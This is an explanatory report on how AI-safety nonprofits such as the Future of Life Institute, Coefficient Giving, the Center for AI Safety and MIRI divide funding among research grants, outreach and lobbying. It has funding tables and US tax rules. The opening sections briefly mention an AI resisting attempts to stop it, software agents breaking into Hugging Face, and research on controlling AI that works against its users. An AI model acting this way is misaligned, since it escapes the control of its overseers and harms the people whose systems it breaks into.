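# How nonprofits working on AI risk combine research funding, public outreach and lobbying

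## What are these organisations, and what three jobs do they do?

A small, fast-growing group of nonprofit organisations works to lower the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a disaster. Most are American, with others in Britain, Switzerland and Germany. They pay for research, campaign to the public and press governments for new rules. Many do only one of these, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American charity set up by five people in 2014, does all three.

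The disasters these organisations fear could come about in two main ways. Someone could use a powerful AI system to do great harm, for instance to design a biological weapon. Or a system could become more capable than the people who built it, act on aims that nobody chose, and resist attempts to stop it. People in the field call an AI that far exceeds human ability *superintelligence*. A *catastrophic risk* is a risk of harm on a very large scale, whether or not humanity would recover. An *existential risk* is the narrower risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, signed a statement that named extinction as a risk from AI, so some of the people building the technology at least say they share this fear.

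Recent events have given the nonprofits more evidence for their concerns. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) cites Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit security holes without human help. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's software agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The break-in was a real failure of control, though very far from extinction. Smith (2026) notes in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that many people in the industry still think the safety fears are overstated. Some nonprofits also address less extreme risks. FLI now campaigns on harm to children, autonomous weapons and lost jobs as well as on superintelligence.

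### Research, outreach and lobbying

For most of these organisations, the research job is *grantmaking*, which means giving money to outside people or organisations to do the work. FLI's doctoral fellowship, for example, paid students to spend their PhDs on AI safety. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from a platform where donors fund projects in public, reports that FLI stopped taking applications in autumn 2026 while it reassesses the programme. Any research results come years later. A fellowship also adds a person to the field, which funders call *field-building*.

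*Public outreach* is work aimed at the public or the press. One example would be a thirty-second advertisement warning that companies are racing to build machines nobody can control. The advertiser hopes viewers will worry, talk about it or sign something. Outreach also includes open letters, films and events. In its best-known letter, from March 2023, FLI asked AI developers to pause work for six months on anything more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that month.

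*Lobbying* means trying to influence a specific law or official decision. For example, a staff member might meet a senator, or more likely the senator's aide, and ask that the senator vote for a particular bill on safety testing.

The three jobs overlap in practice because a grant can pay for research, outreach or lobbying. For example, FLI's Digital Media Accelerator gives grants to people who make online content about AI safety, which looks like grantmaking in a set of accounts but pays for outreach.

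### Where advocacy becomes lobbying

*Advocacy* is broader than lobbying. It covers any effort to change policy, including reports, briefings and expert advice, and much of it does not legally count as lobbying. Alliance for Justice's *What is Lobbying Under the 501(h) Election?* (2021) is a short, clear summary of the US tax rules. (The 501(h) election lets a charity choose to have the tax authority measure its lobbying by what it spends.) Under those rules, *direct lobbying* is a communication with a legislator that expresses a view about specific legislation. *Grassroots lobbying* is a communication with the public that expresses such a view and includes a call to action.

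Under that definition, the advertisement is outreach because it mentions no bill. If it praised a bill before Congress, it would usually still not be lobbying, but adding "call your senator" would make it lobbying. However, Treasury regulations, available in the eCFR (the government's online code), presume that some paid mass-media messages about highly publicised bills are lobbying even without a call to action.

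A similar distinction applies to the meeting. The staff member is doing advocacy if she explains to the senator's aide how companies test their models, and direct lobbying if she asks for a vote on the bill. If she presses a regulator for a stricter rule, she is generally not lobbying for tax purposes, because the IRS, the US tax authority, does not count actions by executive, judicial or administrative bodies as legislation. It does count ballot initiatives and legislators' votes to confirm nominees.

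The differences between these jobs matter in law because most of these organisations are *501(c)(3)s*, US charities whose donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A 501(c)(3) may lobby, but it risks its tax exemption if lobbying becomes a substantial part of what it does, and Political Law Briefing (2026) calls the default test of "substantial" vague. A *501(c)(4)* is a nonprofit that may lobby without limit, but its donors get no charitable deduction. For a donor who pays US tax, a dollar given to a 501(c)(4) for lobbying therefore generally costs more than a dollar given to a charity for research.

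Some money cannot go to politics at all. In September 2026, *Open Thread 451* on Astral Codex Ten, a blog with a large following in the field, said that institutional money was plentiful, but that some partisan organisations, especially candidates, could not take certain kinds of it and needed small donors.

US disclosure law and the European Union's register of lobbyists define lobbying differently, so one organisation can truthfully report different lobbying totals for the same year.

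### Four ways to divide the work

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does all three jobs within one charity. Its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* list grants, policy work and public education among its activities, and it has offices in California, Brussels, London and Washington. In principle, the same people can fund a study, publicise it and take it to a legislator. However, as a 501(c)(3), FLI must keep all its lobbying within the legal limits for charities. It has an affiliate, the Future of Life Foundation, but the foundation's role is to start new organisations and large projects.

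The Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco organisation that published the 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, divides its work between two legal bodies. The charity does technical research, runs a computing cluster for safety researchers, and addresses the public. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4), can lobby much more freely, but it must raise its own money, and donations to it are not tax-deductible. In 2024 the Action Fund sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, meaning that it backed the bill from the start as an outside group and worked for its passage.

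Coefficient Giving, until recently called Open Philanthropy, mostly funds work done by others. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI's progress. Coefficient has also hired a head of AI policy work in Washington. Forbes India's *Change agents*, a profile of Coefficient's main donors, says that their grants extend to policy advocacy and lobbying. A funder like this can move money among the three jobs from year to year without dismissing any of its own staff, which is harder for FLI.

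Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is one of the specialists that receive such grants. It is known for work on how to use an AI system safely even if the system may be working against its users. After the Hugging Face break-in, its chief scientist helped to investigate what OpenAI's agents had done. Redwood does not have to satisfy members or win votes, but it does have to keep the support of its funder, Coefficient, which gave it $36 million in November 2025 and has since lined up more than $70 million over two years. Not every specialist depends so heavily on one source. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names several principal supporters of that group's research and field-building, including Coefficient.

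### Where the money comes from

Most of the money comes from a few rich people. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away, though more of the couple's money has gone to global health than to AI. Jaan Tallinn, who helped found Skype and FLI, started the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Moskovitz became its second funder in 2026. FLI's money comes mainly from an endowment that the programmer Vitalik Buterin created in 2021.

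Money seldom goes straight from the donor to the person doing the work. Moskovitz and Tuna hold a large part of their charitable money in a private foundation, Good Ventures, and more in *donor-advised funds*, which are accounts at a charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in, and later advises the charity where to send the money. Other donors use an adviser such as Longview Philanthropy, or pool their money, as well over a dozen do at the Astralis Foundation.

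Nonprofits then fund one another. In 2025 Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, $25.6 million over three years as *general support*, meaning BlueDot may spend it on any of its work. BlueDot has since become a funder itself, and had made more than 1,200 small grants by November 2026.

Manifund has the best recent figures on AI safety funding, last updated on 1 November 2026. They show what each funder gave in 2025 and what Manifund expects it to give in 2026. Manifund doesn't publish totals, so those in the last row were calculated by adding its figures.

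| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaker, mainly with Moskovitz and Tuna's money | $409m | $1,000m |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to large donors | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund, Britain and Sweden | no figure | $100m |
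| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Tallinn's fund, with Moskovitz from 2026 | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | New joint funding round for several donors | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders | Includes Schmidt Sciences and BlueDot | about $17m | about $53m |
| Sum of the rows | | about $566m | about $1,850m |

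The 2025 figure is firmer than the 2026 one, which is a forecast based partly on weak evidence. The OpenAI Foundation had published no list of its AI grants by 1 November, and Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. Without those two amounts, the 2026 total falls to about $1.4 billion. Double counting matters less. Some of Coefficient's money is counted again in BlueDot's row, for example, but removing BlueDot, Lightcone Commons and Manifund's own grants would lower the total by only $64 million. A large grant may also count in the year the funder commits it, even though the recipient spends it over two or three years.

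The figures cover philanthropic grants for AI safety in a broad sense, including field-building. They exclude what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. They also exclude FLI, whose eight grants for 2025 totalled $7.08 million, and the chipmaker Nvidia's promise of $250 million worth of computing time over five years. They don't separate research from outreach or lobbying. Coefficient's own count for 2025 is $351 million, while Manifund's is $409 million. The counts differ because Coefficient included only technical safety, security and field-building, while Manifund added up the public lists of two whole funds.

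Spending in the field has grown greatly, even allowing for large errors in the figures. The Centre for Effective Altruism put the field's total spending in 2017 at about $9 million. Manifund's Trace database lists $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003, though Manifund warns that software assigned most of the subject labels and some of the sums are guesses.

Most of the money comes from one funder, Coefficient, which accounts for about 72% of the 2025 total and a little over half of what Manifund expects for 2026. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's fame had not yet brought in many new ones.

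That may be about to change. Anthropic has now listed its shares on the stock market, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Before the listing, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away 10% of that each year, annual giving would be nearly $40 billion across all causes. The estimate is a projection from share prices, and nobody knows how much of the money would go to AI safety.

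It would also tie the field more closely to the companies its members worry about. TNW, a technology news site, notes that founders' shares, employees' shares and corporate budgets all come from the same few firms. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth also depends on AI, so a crash in the industry would hit old and new donors together. A commenter on his draft thought this might be fine, since the money would matter less if AI had stalled. Some organisations have tried to distance themselves from the industry. FLI and Astralis take no money from the big AI companies. Coefficient says that when it invests in a for-profit AI company, it will by default donate the shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial stake in the policies it pays people to argue for.

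## How does the Future of Life Institute divide its money?

In 2024 FLI spent about half of its money on grants, three-tenths on policy and an eighth on public education. In 2025 it spent more than two and a half times as much, and grants took a larger share. However, many of the grants pay for outreach or advocacy instead of research. FLI's accounts also cover only one part of a network of *related organisations*, which are legally separate but share directors, staff or funds.

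### Grants first, paid staff later

FLI started as a funder. Soon after it was founded in 2014, Elon Musk gave it money for what FLI calls the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, puts the 2015 round at $7 million for 37 projects. The site is a weak source, but the figure is plausible. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, which summarises FLI's tax filings, shows total spending of $9.4 million from 2015 to 2018.

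FLI soon added outreach. In 2017 it published the Asilomar Principles, a list of aims for the safe development of AI, which more than 5,700 people have signed. Its filings show no salaries from 2014 to 2020. In 2021, the first year it paid salaries, FLI paid $124,136 to a director of US and international policy and $62,118 to Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder who is now its executive director. Volunteers may well have pressed governments for new rules before then.

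A shortage of money probably explains much of the delay. In 2020 FLI spent only $469,000 and relied on modest gifts, such as $176,000 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars. By 2024 FLI had 29 employees.

The Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2024* explains why FLI combines research funding, public outreach and lobbying. It was written a decade after FLI was founded, so these may not be the founders' original reasons. FLI funds other people's work because it thinks the field is short of money. It employs policy staff to bring technical expertise to public institutions, and communications staff to explain the technology to policymakers, engineers and the public. Aguirre and Max Tegmark, FLI's president, argue that companies will keep cutting corners on safety as long as nobody oversees them.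 After California's governor vetoed SB 1047, the AI safety bill, they concluded that progress would take coordinated work "across multiple fronts".

### Spending in 2024

The annual report also has the clearest published breakdown of FLI's money by type of work. Each share given here is the amount divided by the total.

| Job | Spending in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grantmaking | $8.45m | 48.6% |
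| Policy research, outreach and advocacy | $5.32m | 30.6% |
| Scientific and technical education and outreach | $2.08m | 12.0% |
| Management and general | $1.55m | 8.9% |
| Total | $17.40m | 100% |

The grantmaking figure in the Future of Life Institute's annual report includes more than grants to other charities. The institute's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024 show $7.26 million in grants to charitable organisations and $1.19 million for "contracts and awards", which add up exactly to that figure. Grants to other charities alone were 42% of spending. An older version of the institute's *Finances* page gives 49% for "grants to other organizations", which is right only if contracts and awards count as grants.

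The division between outreach and policy is blurry too. FLI's name for its policy line includes the word "outreach", and FLI probably charged some of its marketing to that line, though an outsider can't tell how much. The audited accounts show $1.86 million for marketing and communication. If FLI had charged all of that to the education and outreach line, only about $230,000 would have remained for everything else on the line, and the communications director alone earned $201,500.

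About 5% of the policy line went to hired lobbyists in 2024. Siviq, a site that republishes data from nonprofits' tax returns, lists their fees as $277,827, which excludes any time FLI's own staff spent lobbying. FLI spent $1.57 million on its policy programme in Europe, where the EU's AI Act came into force that August. Other policy projects that year included a campaign against deepfakes, work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, and an index that grades AI companies on safety.

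### What changed in 2025

The Future of Life Institute's spending rose to $46.2 million in 2025. Its *Financial Statements* for that year list costs by type, such as payroll or travel, and group all programme work except grants under "other programs", without separating outreach from policy. Readers can therefore compare the two years fully by type of cost, but only partly by purpose.

| Type of cost | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Share of 2025 |
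|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charitable organisations | $9.20m | $7.26m | $26.72m | 57.9% |
| Marketing and communications | $0.96m | $1.86m | $5.79m | 12.5% |
| Payroll | $2.59m | $3.56m | $5.02m | 10.9% |
| Legal and professional fees | $1.90m | $2.03m | $4.37m | 9.5% |
| Contracts and awards | $0.66m | $1.19m | $2.00m | 4.3% |
| Travel and events | $0.49m | $0.85m | $1.72m | 3.7% |
| Everything else | $0.52m | $0.64m | $0.57m | 1.2% |
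| Total | $16.32m | $17.40m | $46.19m | 100% |

Grants account for about two-thirds of the increase in spending from 2024 to 2025. Marketing tripled, and for the first time in these three years it cost more than payroll, which rose by 41%. These figures don't include the advertisements that FLI ran in 2026.

FLI's spending by purpose can still be roughly compared between 2024 and 2025. If its contracts and awards in 2025 were again part of its grantmaking, grantmaking came to $28.7 million, or 62% of spending. Outreach and policy together came to $15.6 million, or 34%, and management took 4%. On these figures, FLI more than doubled its spending on outreach and policy, though their share fell from 43% in 2024.

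Grants to charities made up 56% of FLI's spending in 2023, 42% in 2024 and 58% in 2025. One year's share doesn't establish a settled policy, because a few large grants can change it substantially and the year in which a grant appears depends partly on accounting. FLI records an unconditional grant when it makes the promise, and a conditional one when the recipient has substantially met the conditions.

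### What the grants pay for

FLI is known for funding AI safety research, but the six grants it highlights in its 2024 annual report, worth $4.15 million together, suggest that its grant spending is not the same as its research spending.

Only one of the grants went to a university. The University of Virginia received $109,564 for Anton Korinek's research on the economics of very powerful AI. The Federation of American Scientists received $1.5 million over 18 months to study how AI affects nuclear weapons, biology and cyber security, with the aim of informing policy. Three more grants were for advocacy or outreach. Encode, a group of young campaigners, received $250,000 as general support. The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, received $294,160 to promote long-term thinking among politicians. Tarbell received $150,000 to pay journalists for reporting on harms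 from AI.

The largest grant, $1.85 million, is the hardest to classify because it was general support for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which promotes research, tries to shape policy and builds a community around both. By purpose, about 3% of the highlighted money was for academic research, 36% for policy research, 17% for advocacy and outreach, and 45% for a mixture. None of the six grants was solely for technical work on making AI systems safe.

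These are only the highlights that FLI chose. Its 2024 tax return, the latest with a full list, includes every American organisation that received a sizeable grant. The amounts differ from those in the annual report, probably because FLI approved some grants in 2024 and paid them in instalments. For example, the return lists $750,000 for the Federation of American Scientists, half of what FLI approved. The groupings below are a judgement based on the purposes FLI gave in the return.

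| Purpose | Recipient | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, for work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI | $365,000 | 5.8% |
| Research on AI policy and governance | Federation of American Scientists, Legal Priorities, Metagov | $780,000 | 12.4% |
| Research on nuclear war | Universities, through CAF America | $619,861 | 9.9% |
| Outreach and education | Foresight Institute, Effct | $257,000 | 4.1% |
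| Advocacy | Future Coalition, a 501(c)(4) | $25,000 | 0.4% |
| General support | IASEAI | $1,500,000 | 23.9% |
| Several projects of different kinds | Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $2,470,096 | 39.3% |
| Conservation of biodiversity | Wise Ancestors (related organisation) | $169,000 | 2.7% |
| "Collective action problems" | Longview Philanthropy | $100,000 | 1.6% |
| Total | | $6,285,957 | 100% |

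At least 28% of this money was for research, though more than a third of that went to research on nuclear war. The true share is probably higher because the largest item went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes money on to projects that other people run. In 2024, FLI used it to pay Encode, Tarbell, The Elders, the Collective Intelligence Project and some university research on nuclear war. If the first three received the full amounts in the annual report, about $1.8 million was left for the last two. Counting all of that as research would raise the share to 56%, not including any research that IASEAI did with its general support.

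Wise Ancestors is the only recipient on the list that FLI's latest accounts identify as related, because Aguirre sits on its board. It received less than 3% of the money, and its work on conserving biodiversity is the furthest from AI. FLI gave another $1.05 million to recipients abroad, nearly two-thirds of it in sub-Saharan Africa, but the return doesn't state what those grants were for.

FLI also funds some research outside its grants. In 2024 its best-paid contractor was Mithril Security, which received $1.45 million for research and development on the security of computing hardware and software used for AI. This payment for services was about four times the grant for work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI. FLI also took on four new fellows that year, two doctoral students and two postdoctoral researchers, to work on AI safety. No single line of FLI's accounts therefore shows its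 total spending on research.

Less information is public for 2025. The eight grants on the Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* page total $7.08 million, or about a quarter of the $26.7 million in the accounts. FLI made many of the other grants through open calls for proposals. Most of the eight fund efforts to reach particular audiences through investigative journalism, film and online video, a religious initiative in Utah, and a project on AI and family life. Another supports a fellowship for people starting careers in European AI policy. CARMA, which studies the risks of very powerful AI and promotes its findings, received general support, and IASEAI received general support again.

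### Why FLI reported an income of $85,000

In its 2024 annual report, FLI reported total income of "about $85,000" for the year and said its endowment covered the rest of its spending. ProPublica's summary of FLI's own tax return for the same year shows revenue of $21.3 million, about 250 times as much.

The difference comes from a single gift of $21,050,000 in donated investments, which FLI received in 2024. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation*, a database entry on a related charity, lists a grant of the same amount to FLI. FLI's other contributions that year totaled $86,620, and it earned about $136,000 in interest and dividends. In the older version of its finances page, FLI described the $85,000 more carefully, as income "from individual and new donors". In its annual report, FLI changed that phrase to "total income", which is wrong under ordinary accounting.

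FLI seems to treat drawing on Lightcone's money as spending its own savings, not as income. This is understandable, since the money came from FLI, as the next part explains. But Lightcone is a separate legal body, and a reader who knew only the annual report would misunderstand FLI's position. FLI began 2024 with net assets of only $1.2 million, so it could not have covered a $17 million gap from its own reserves. Its net assets also grew by $3.9 million over the year.

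In 2025, Lightcone gave FLI $45,197,838, and the auditors reported that one donor supplied 99% of FLI's revenue. All other contributions came to about $37,000. On its current *Finances* page, FLI cites more than 1,800 donations since its founding and says it aims for a more diverse funding base. Those donations may matter to FLI in other ways, but they now provide almost none of its money. FLI spent nothing on fundraising in 2025, and it refuses money from governments and AI companies.

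This arrangement frees FLI from having to please new donors, which is unusual in a field where most groups depend on outside grants. Because one related foundation pays for nearly everything, the people who run it also have a great deal of say over FLI's future.

### Where the endowment went

FLI recorded contributions of $670.5 million in 2021, nearly all of it from Buterin. After losses on the assets, it had $537.1 million at the end of that year. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* show that it lost another $150.8 million on investments in 2022 and gave away $372.7 million in grants. It had $11.6 million left at the end of 2022.

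Around half of the money from those grants went to setting up two new related organisations. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25.0 million to establish and fund the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but that can't be right, because the two organisations' 2022 returns already show similar sums. Holdings, another site that compiles nonprofit data, lists revenue and assets of $25.0 million from the Future of Life Foundation's return, and Siviq lists revenue of $163.3 million from Lightcone's. Kindora's list of grants is incomplete and doesn't account for most of the other $185 million from 2022.

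Lightcone now holds most, and perhaps all, of the money that FLI describes as its endowment. At the end of 2025 FLI itself had net assets of $4.3 million, enough for about five weeks of spending at that year's rate. FLI now uses the phrase "funds functioning as an endowment", which in nonprofit accounting usually means money that a board has chosen to set aside and may still spend. A true endowment comes with a donor's instruction to preserve the original sum, but Buterin attached no conditions to his gift.

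Lightcone's current size is uncertain. Its 2022 return shows assets of $147.7 million. Kindora shows a later figure of $174.4 million with no label or reliable date, though its position on the page suggests that it is total assets. The expenses listed beside it, $34.1 million, would fit 2024, when Lightcone gave FLI $21 million, much better than 2023, when it gave only $4.25 million. If Lightcone did have $174.4 million at the end of 2024, its 2025 grant to FLI alone used about 26% of that. Universities and foundations that want an endowment to last typically spend around 5% a year. Without investment gains or new gifts, Lightcone could support FLI at the 2025 level for about four years, counting 2025, and for less if it kept funding other groups.

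Lightcone, a foundation that FLI created, has also been funding other groups. Kindora's entry includes $46 million in grants from Lightcone over two years, apparently 2023 and 2024. FLI received 55% of this, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation $10.75 million, the Improve the News Foundation $8.0 million and the Beneficial AI Foundation $1.9 million. The $20.7 million that went to the other three does not appear as spending in FLI's accounts. Working out how the whole network divides its money would require adding up the accounts of every body in it and removing the transfers between them.

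The network has grown to at least eight organisations besides FLI. According to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 accounts, Aguirre sits on the boards of seven other nonprofits:

- Lightcone Foundation
- Future of Life Foundation
- Future of Life Europe
- Future of Life Asia
- Future of Life Action and Research
- Wise Ancestors
- Windfall Trust

The accounts also list the Beneficial AI Foundation as related. These bodies share costs as well as directors. At the end of 2025 they owed FLI $1.13 million, mostly for payroll and other bills that FLI had paid on behalf of the Future of Life Foundation. FLI owed that foundation $430,343 for consultants. Tegmark took no salary from FLI in 2024, but related organisations paid him $457,840.

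The accounts list no grants from FLI to any related organisation in 2025, but they don't name the recipients of the $26.7 million. FLI's tax return for 2025 should show whether any of that money went to related organisations.

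## How have other organisations divided the same work?

FLI can do all three jobs itself because a related foundation pays nearly all its costs. Coefficient Giving has far more money but gives almost all of it to other groups. The Center for AI Safety keeps its lobbying in a separate legal body. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small charity in Berkeley, California, gave up most of its technical research to campaign. ControlAI, a campaign group most active in Britain, does outreach and lobbying but has no programme for funding research.

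### Coefficient Giving pays other people

Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI*, the web page of its main AI fund, lists more than 570 grants and four kinds of work the fund supports: technical safety research, governance and policy, "capacity building" (roughly what other funders call field-building), and new projects that would matter most if transformative AI came soon. *Transformative AI* means AI powerful enough to change society drastically.

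Coefficient has no separate heading for outreach or lobbying, but it funds at least some outreach under capacity building. In a call for applications to that programme, Rose and Bergal listed magazines, podcasts, videos, training courses and events among the things Coefficient had paid for. So a video about AI risk might count as capacity building at Coefficient and as outreach at FLI.

Two published sources give a rough division of Coefficient Giving's recent spending. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) has the amounts for technical research, and a later post by the head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking has the totals. The middle row shows the totals minus the amounts for technical research.

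| Kind of work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety research | $46m | $157m | no figure |
| Security and field-building | $122m | $194m | no figure |
| Total | $168m | $351m | over $1,000m expected |

If both sets of figures count grants in the same way, technical research grew from 27% of the total to 45% in a single year. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, explains in his letter that better AI models had made safety experiments easier to run. By early 2025 the technical team thought the field had enough promising lines of research but was short of money and people. It issued an open call for proposals, which Longterm Wiki describes as a $40 million programme covering 21 research areas, and changed its approval process to answer faster.

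Coefficient's totals have no heading for policy, and it isn't clear whether they include policy grants under another name. Its public list of grants is probably too incomplete to settle this. Manifund counted 226 AI safety grants on the list for 2025 in an earlier edition of its bulletin, while Berger says the technical team alone made more than 200. Unless the other teams made very few grants, the list must omit many.

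In March 2026, Berger warned that Coefficient Giving might not increase its AI giving much that year, because some teams would spend their time creating new organisations that could absorb more money later. But in August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its staff had come to expect transformative AI sooner. They also thought a wave of new donors might be coming, and wanted organisations ready to use the money well.

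Coefficient has also made grants easier to approve. A typical grant now needs active agreement from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve a $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

Paying others suits an organisation that isn't sure what will work. Berger writes that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well, so it funds a range of approaches. He also warns that large funders tend to decide on the answer and then treat the groups they fund "almost like subcontractors". Paying others also lets a small staff use a large budget. Manifund put Coefficient's AI safety staff at about 70 people, who moved around $400 million in 2025. They couldn't do that much research and campaigning themselves,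 and even as a funder Coefficient names staff time as the main limit on its growth.

Coefficient says its AI teams have traditionally spent almost no time arguing for particular policies. They fund many groups to develop, debate and promote policies, and accept that these groups will disagree with Coefficient and with each other. Some grantees have backed nearly opposite policies. Others regularly criticise the leading AI companies or propose rules that almost all of those companies seem to oppose.

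Party politics has been more awkward. Nearly all the American policy work that Coefficient supports is nonpartisan or involves both parties. In late 2024 its staff thought work with conservatives was especially neglected, because most people in AI policy leaned left. But Good Ventures, its largest source of money, did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, so Coefficient recommended those grants to its other donors. Those donors turn down most of its recommendations. Its staff maintained that good proposals were scarcer than money, since millions of dollars were available to fund them. A conservative group seeking money might disagree, because it could no longer ask the biggest donor in the field.

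That dependence on one donor has eased a little. In 2025 Coefficient directed more than $1 billion across all its causes. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, over twice as much as the year before. It dropped the name Open Philanthropy that November, partly to show that it now works with many donors.

A month earlier, Coefficient Giving had renamed its AI programme, previously called Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence. Its *AI Program Update* (2025) explains that some people had thought the organisation opposed technology in general. The programme's priorities stayed the same. Coefficient still thought most of the best opportunities lay in preventing the worst disasters, because markets neglect that work, competition discourages companies from spending enough on safety, and governments have reacted slowly.

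The donors have partly separated their finances from the AI companies. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz gave FLI $1 million about a decade ago. In 2017 they gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit through their foundation, and in 2021 Moskovitz invested in Anthropic. According to Forbes India, they moved the Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, partly to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. By mid-November the stake was worth an estimated $500 million. Their grants now often fund attempts to influence OpenAI and Anthropic from outside.

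Coefficient may also be taking on a little more of the political work itself. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) says Watney is responsible for American AI policy and for "government relations", which usually means dealing with officials on an organisation's own behalf. He came from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that he co-founded and that Coefficient had supported from early on.

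Coefficient has the legal structure to do some lobbying. InfluenceWatch, a watchdog site with a conservative slant, describes several related bodies that became independent in 2017, including the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. An American nonprofit's "action fund" is usually a 501(c)(4). Longterm Wiki calls Coefficient a limited liability company, which could also be right because Coefficient works through more than one body.

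### The Center for AI Safety separates its lobbying

The Center for AI Safety describes its work as research, policy and field-building. The charity does most of this work. It had an operating budget of about $7.2 million in 2024, according to *Center for AI Safety Inc* in the charity database Impala.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund started in July 2023, a couple of months after the charity published its statement on extinction risk. Cause IQ, which compiles tax filings, shows that it had two employees, raised $718,870 and spent $139,139 by the end of that year. It was still applying for 501(c)(4) status and had not yet sponsored SB 1047, so it would be unfair to compare that spending with the charity's 2024 budget, of which it was about 2%. The Action Fund was almost certainly busier the next year. Its 2024 return on Siviq shows unpaid bills and accrued costs rising from $28,254 to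 $128,405, though that is a poor guide to its total spending.

Tax law is the obvious reason for the split. Suppose researchers at the charity find that a new model gives dangerously good advice on making a virus. The charity can publish the finding and explain it to anyone, including legislators. The Action Fund can then ask those legislators to vote for a bill on testing such models without using up the charity's limited lobbying allowance.

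The Action Fund and the charity are legally separate, but their work overlaps. Cause IQ lists policy research, workshops and conferences among the Action Fund's programmes, along with lobbying, and the charity counts policy as part of its own work. A legislator who met people from both could easily think they were one organisation.

The two bodies have to raise their money separately, and fundraising matters more to them than to FLI. The charity recently hired Josué Estrada, who had worked in philanthropy and technology, as chief operating officer. His job is to run its operations and to seek long-term support from institutions and rich individuals "in tech and beyond".

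### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute changed jobs

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped to found MIRI, one of the oldest organisations in the field, in 2000. For years it mainly did technical research on alignment, much of it mathematical. By the end of 2024 it mainly worked on communications and policy, though it still did some research.

The change began well before MIRI announced it. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) reports that its spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and fell to $5.4 million in 2022. Between those years, it started to reconsider its strategy and scaled back its plans for alignment research. Its newsletter stopped after July 2022 and resumed in April 2024.

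In 2023 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began to address a much wider audience. That March, after the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in an open letter, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide stop to large training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models.

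MIRI made its new strategy official in January 2024. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) briefly explains the reasoning.

1. Superintelligence will probably be disastrous unless someone solves the alignment problem before anyone builds it.
2. MIRI had become increasingly pessimistic that researchers would solve the problem in time.
3. Someone therefore has to delay superintelligence, for long enough that the world can find another way forward.
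4. A single company or country can't do this by stopping on its own, because its competitors would carry on. It takes agreements between governments.
5. Governments will only make such agreements if officials and the public understand the danger, so MIRI should put its effort into explaining it.

MIRI had become more optimistic about international agreements "relatively speaking", but that doesn't mean it thought them likely. It was choosing between agreements and research, and considered both unlikely to succeed. Someone who estimates those chances differently could accept most of its argument and still spend the money on research. Coefficient, for example, more than tripled its technical grants the year after MIRI changed course, because it thought research had become easier to do well.

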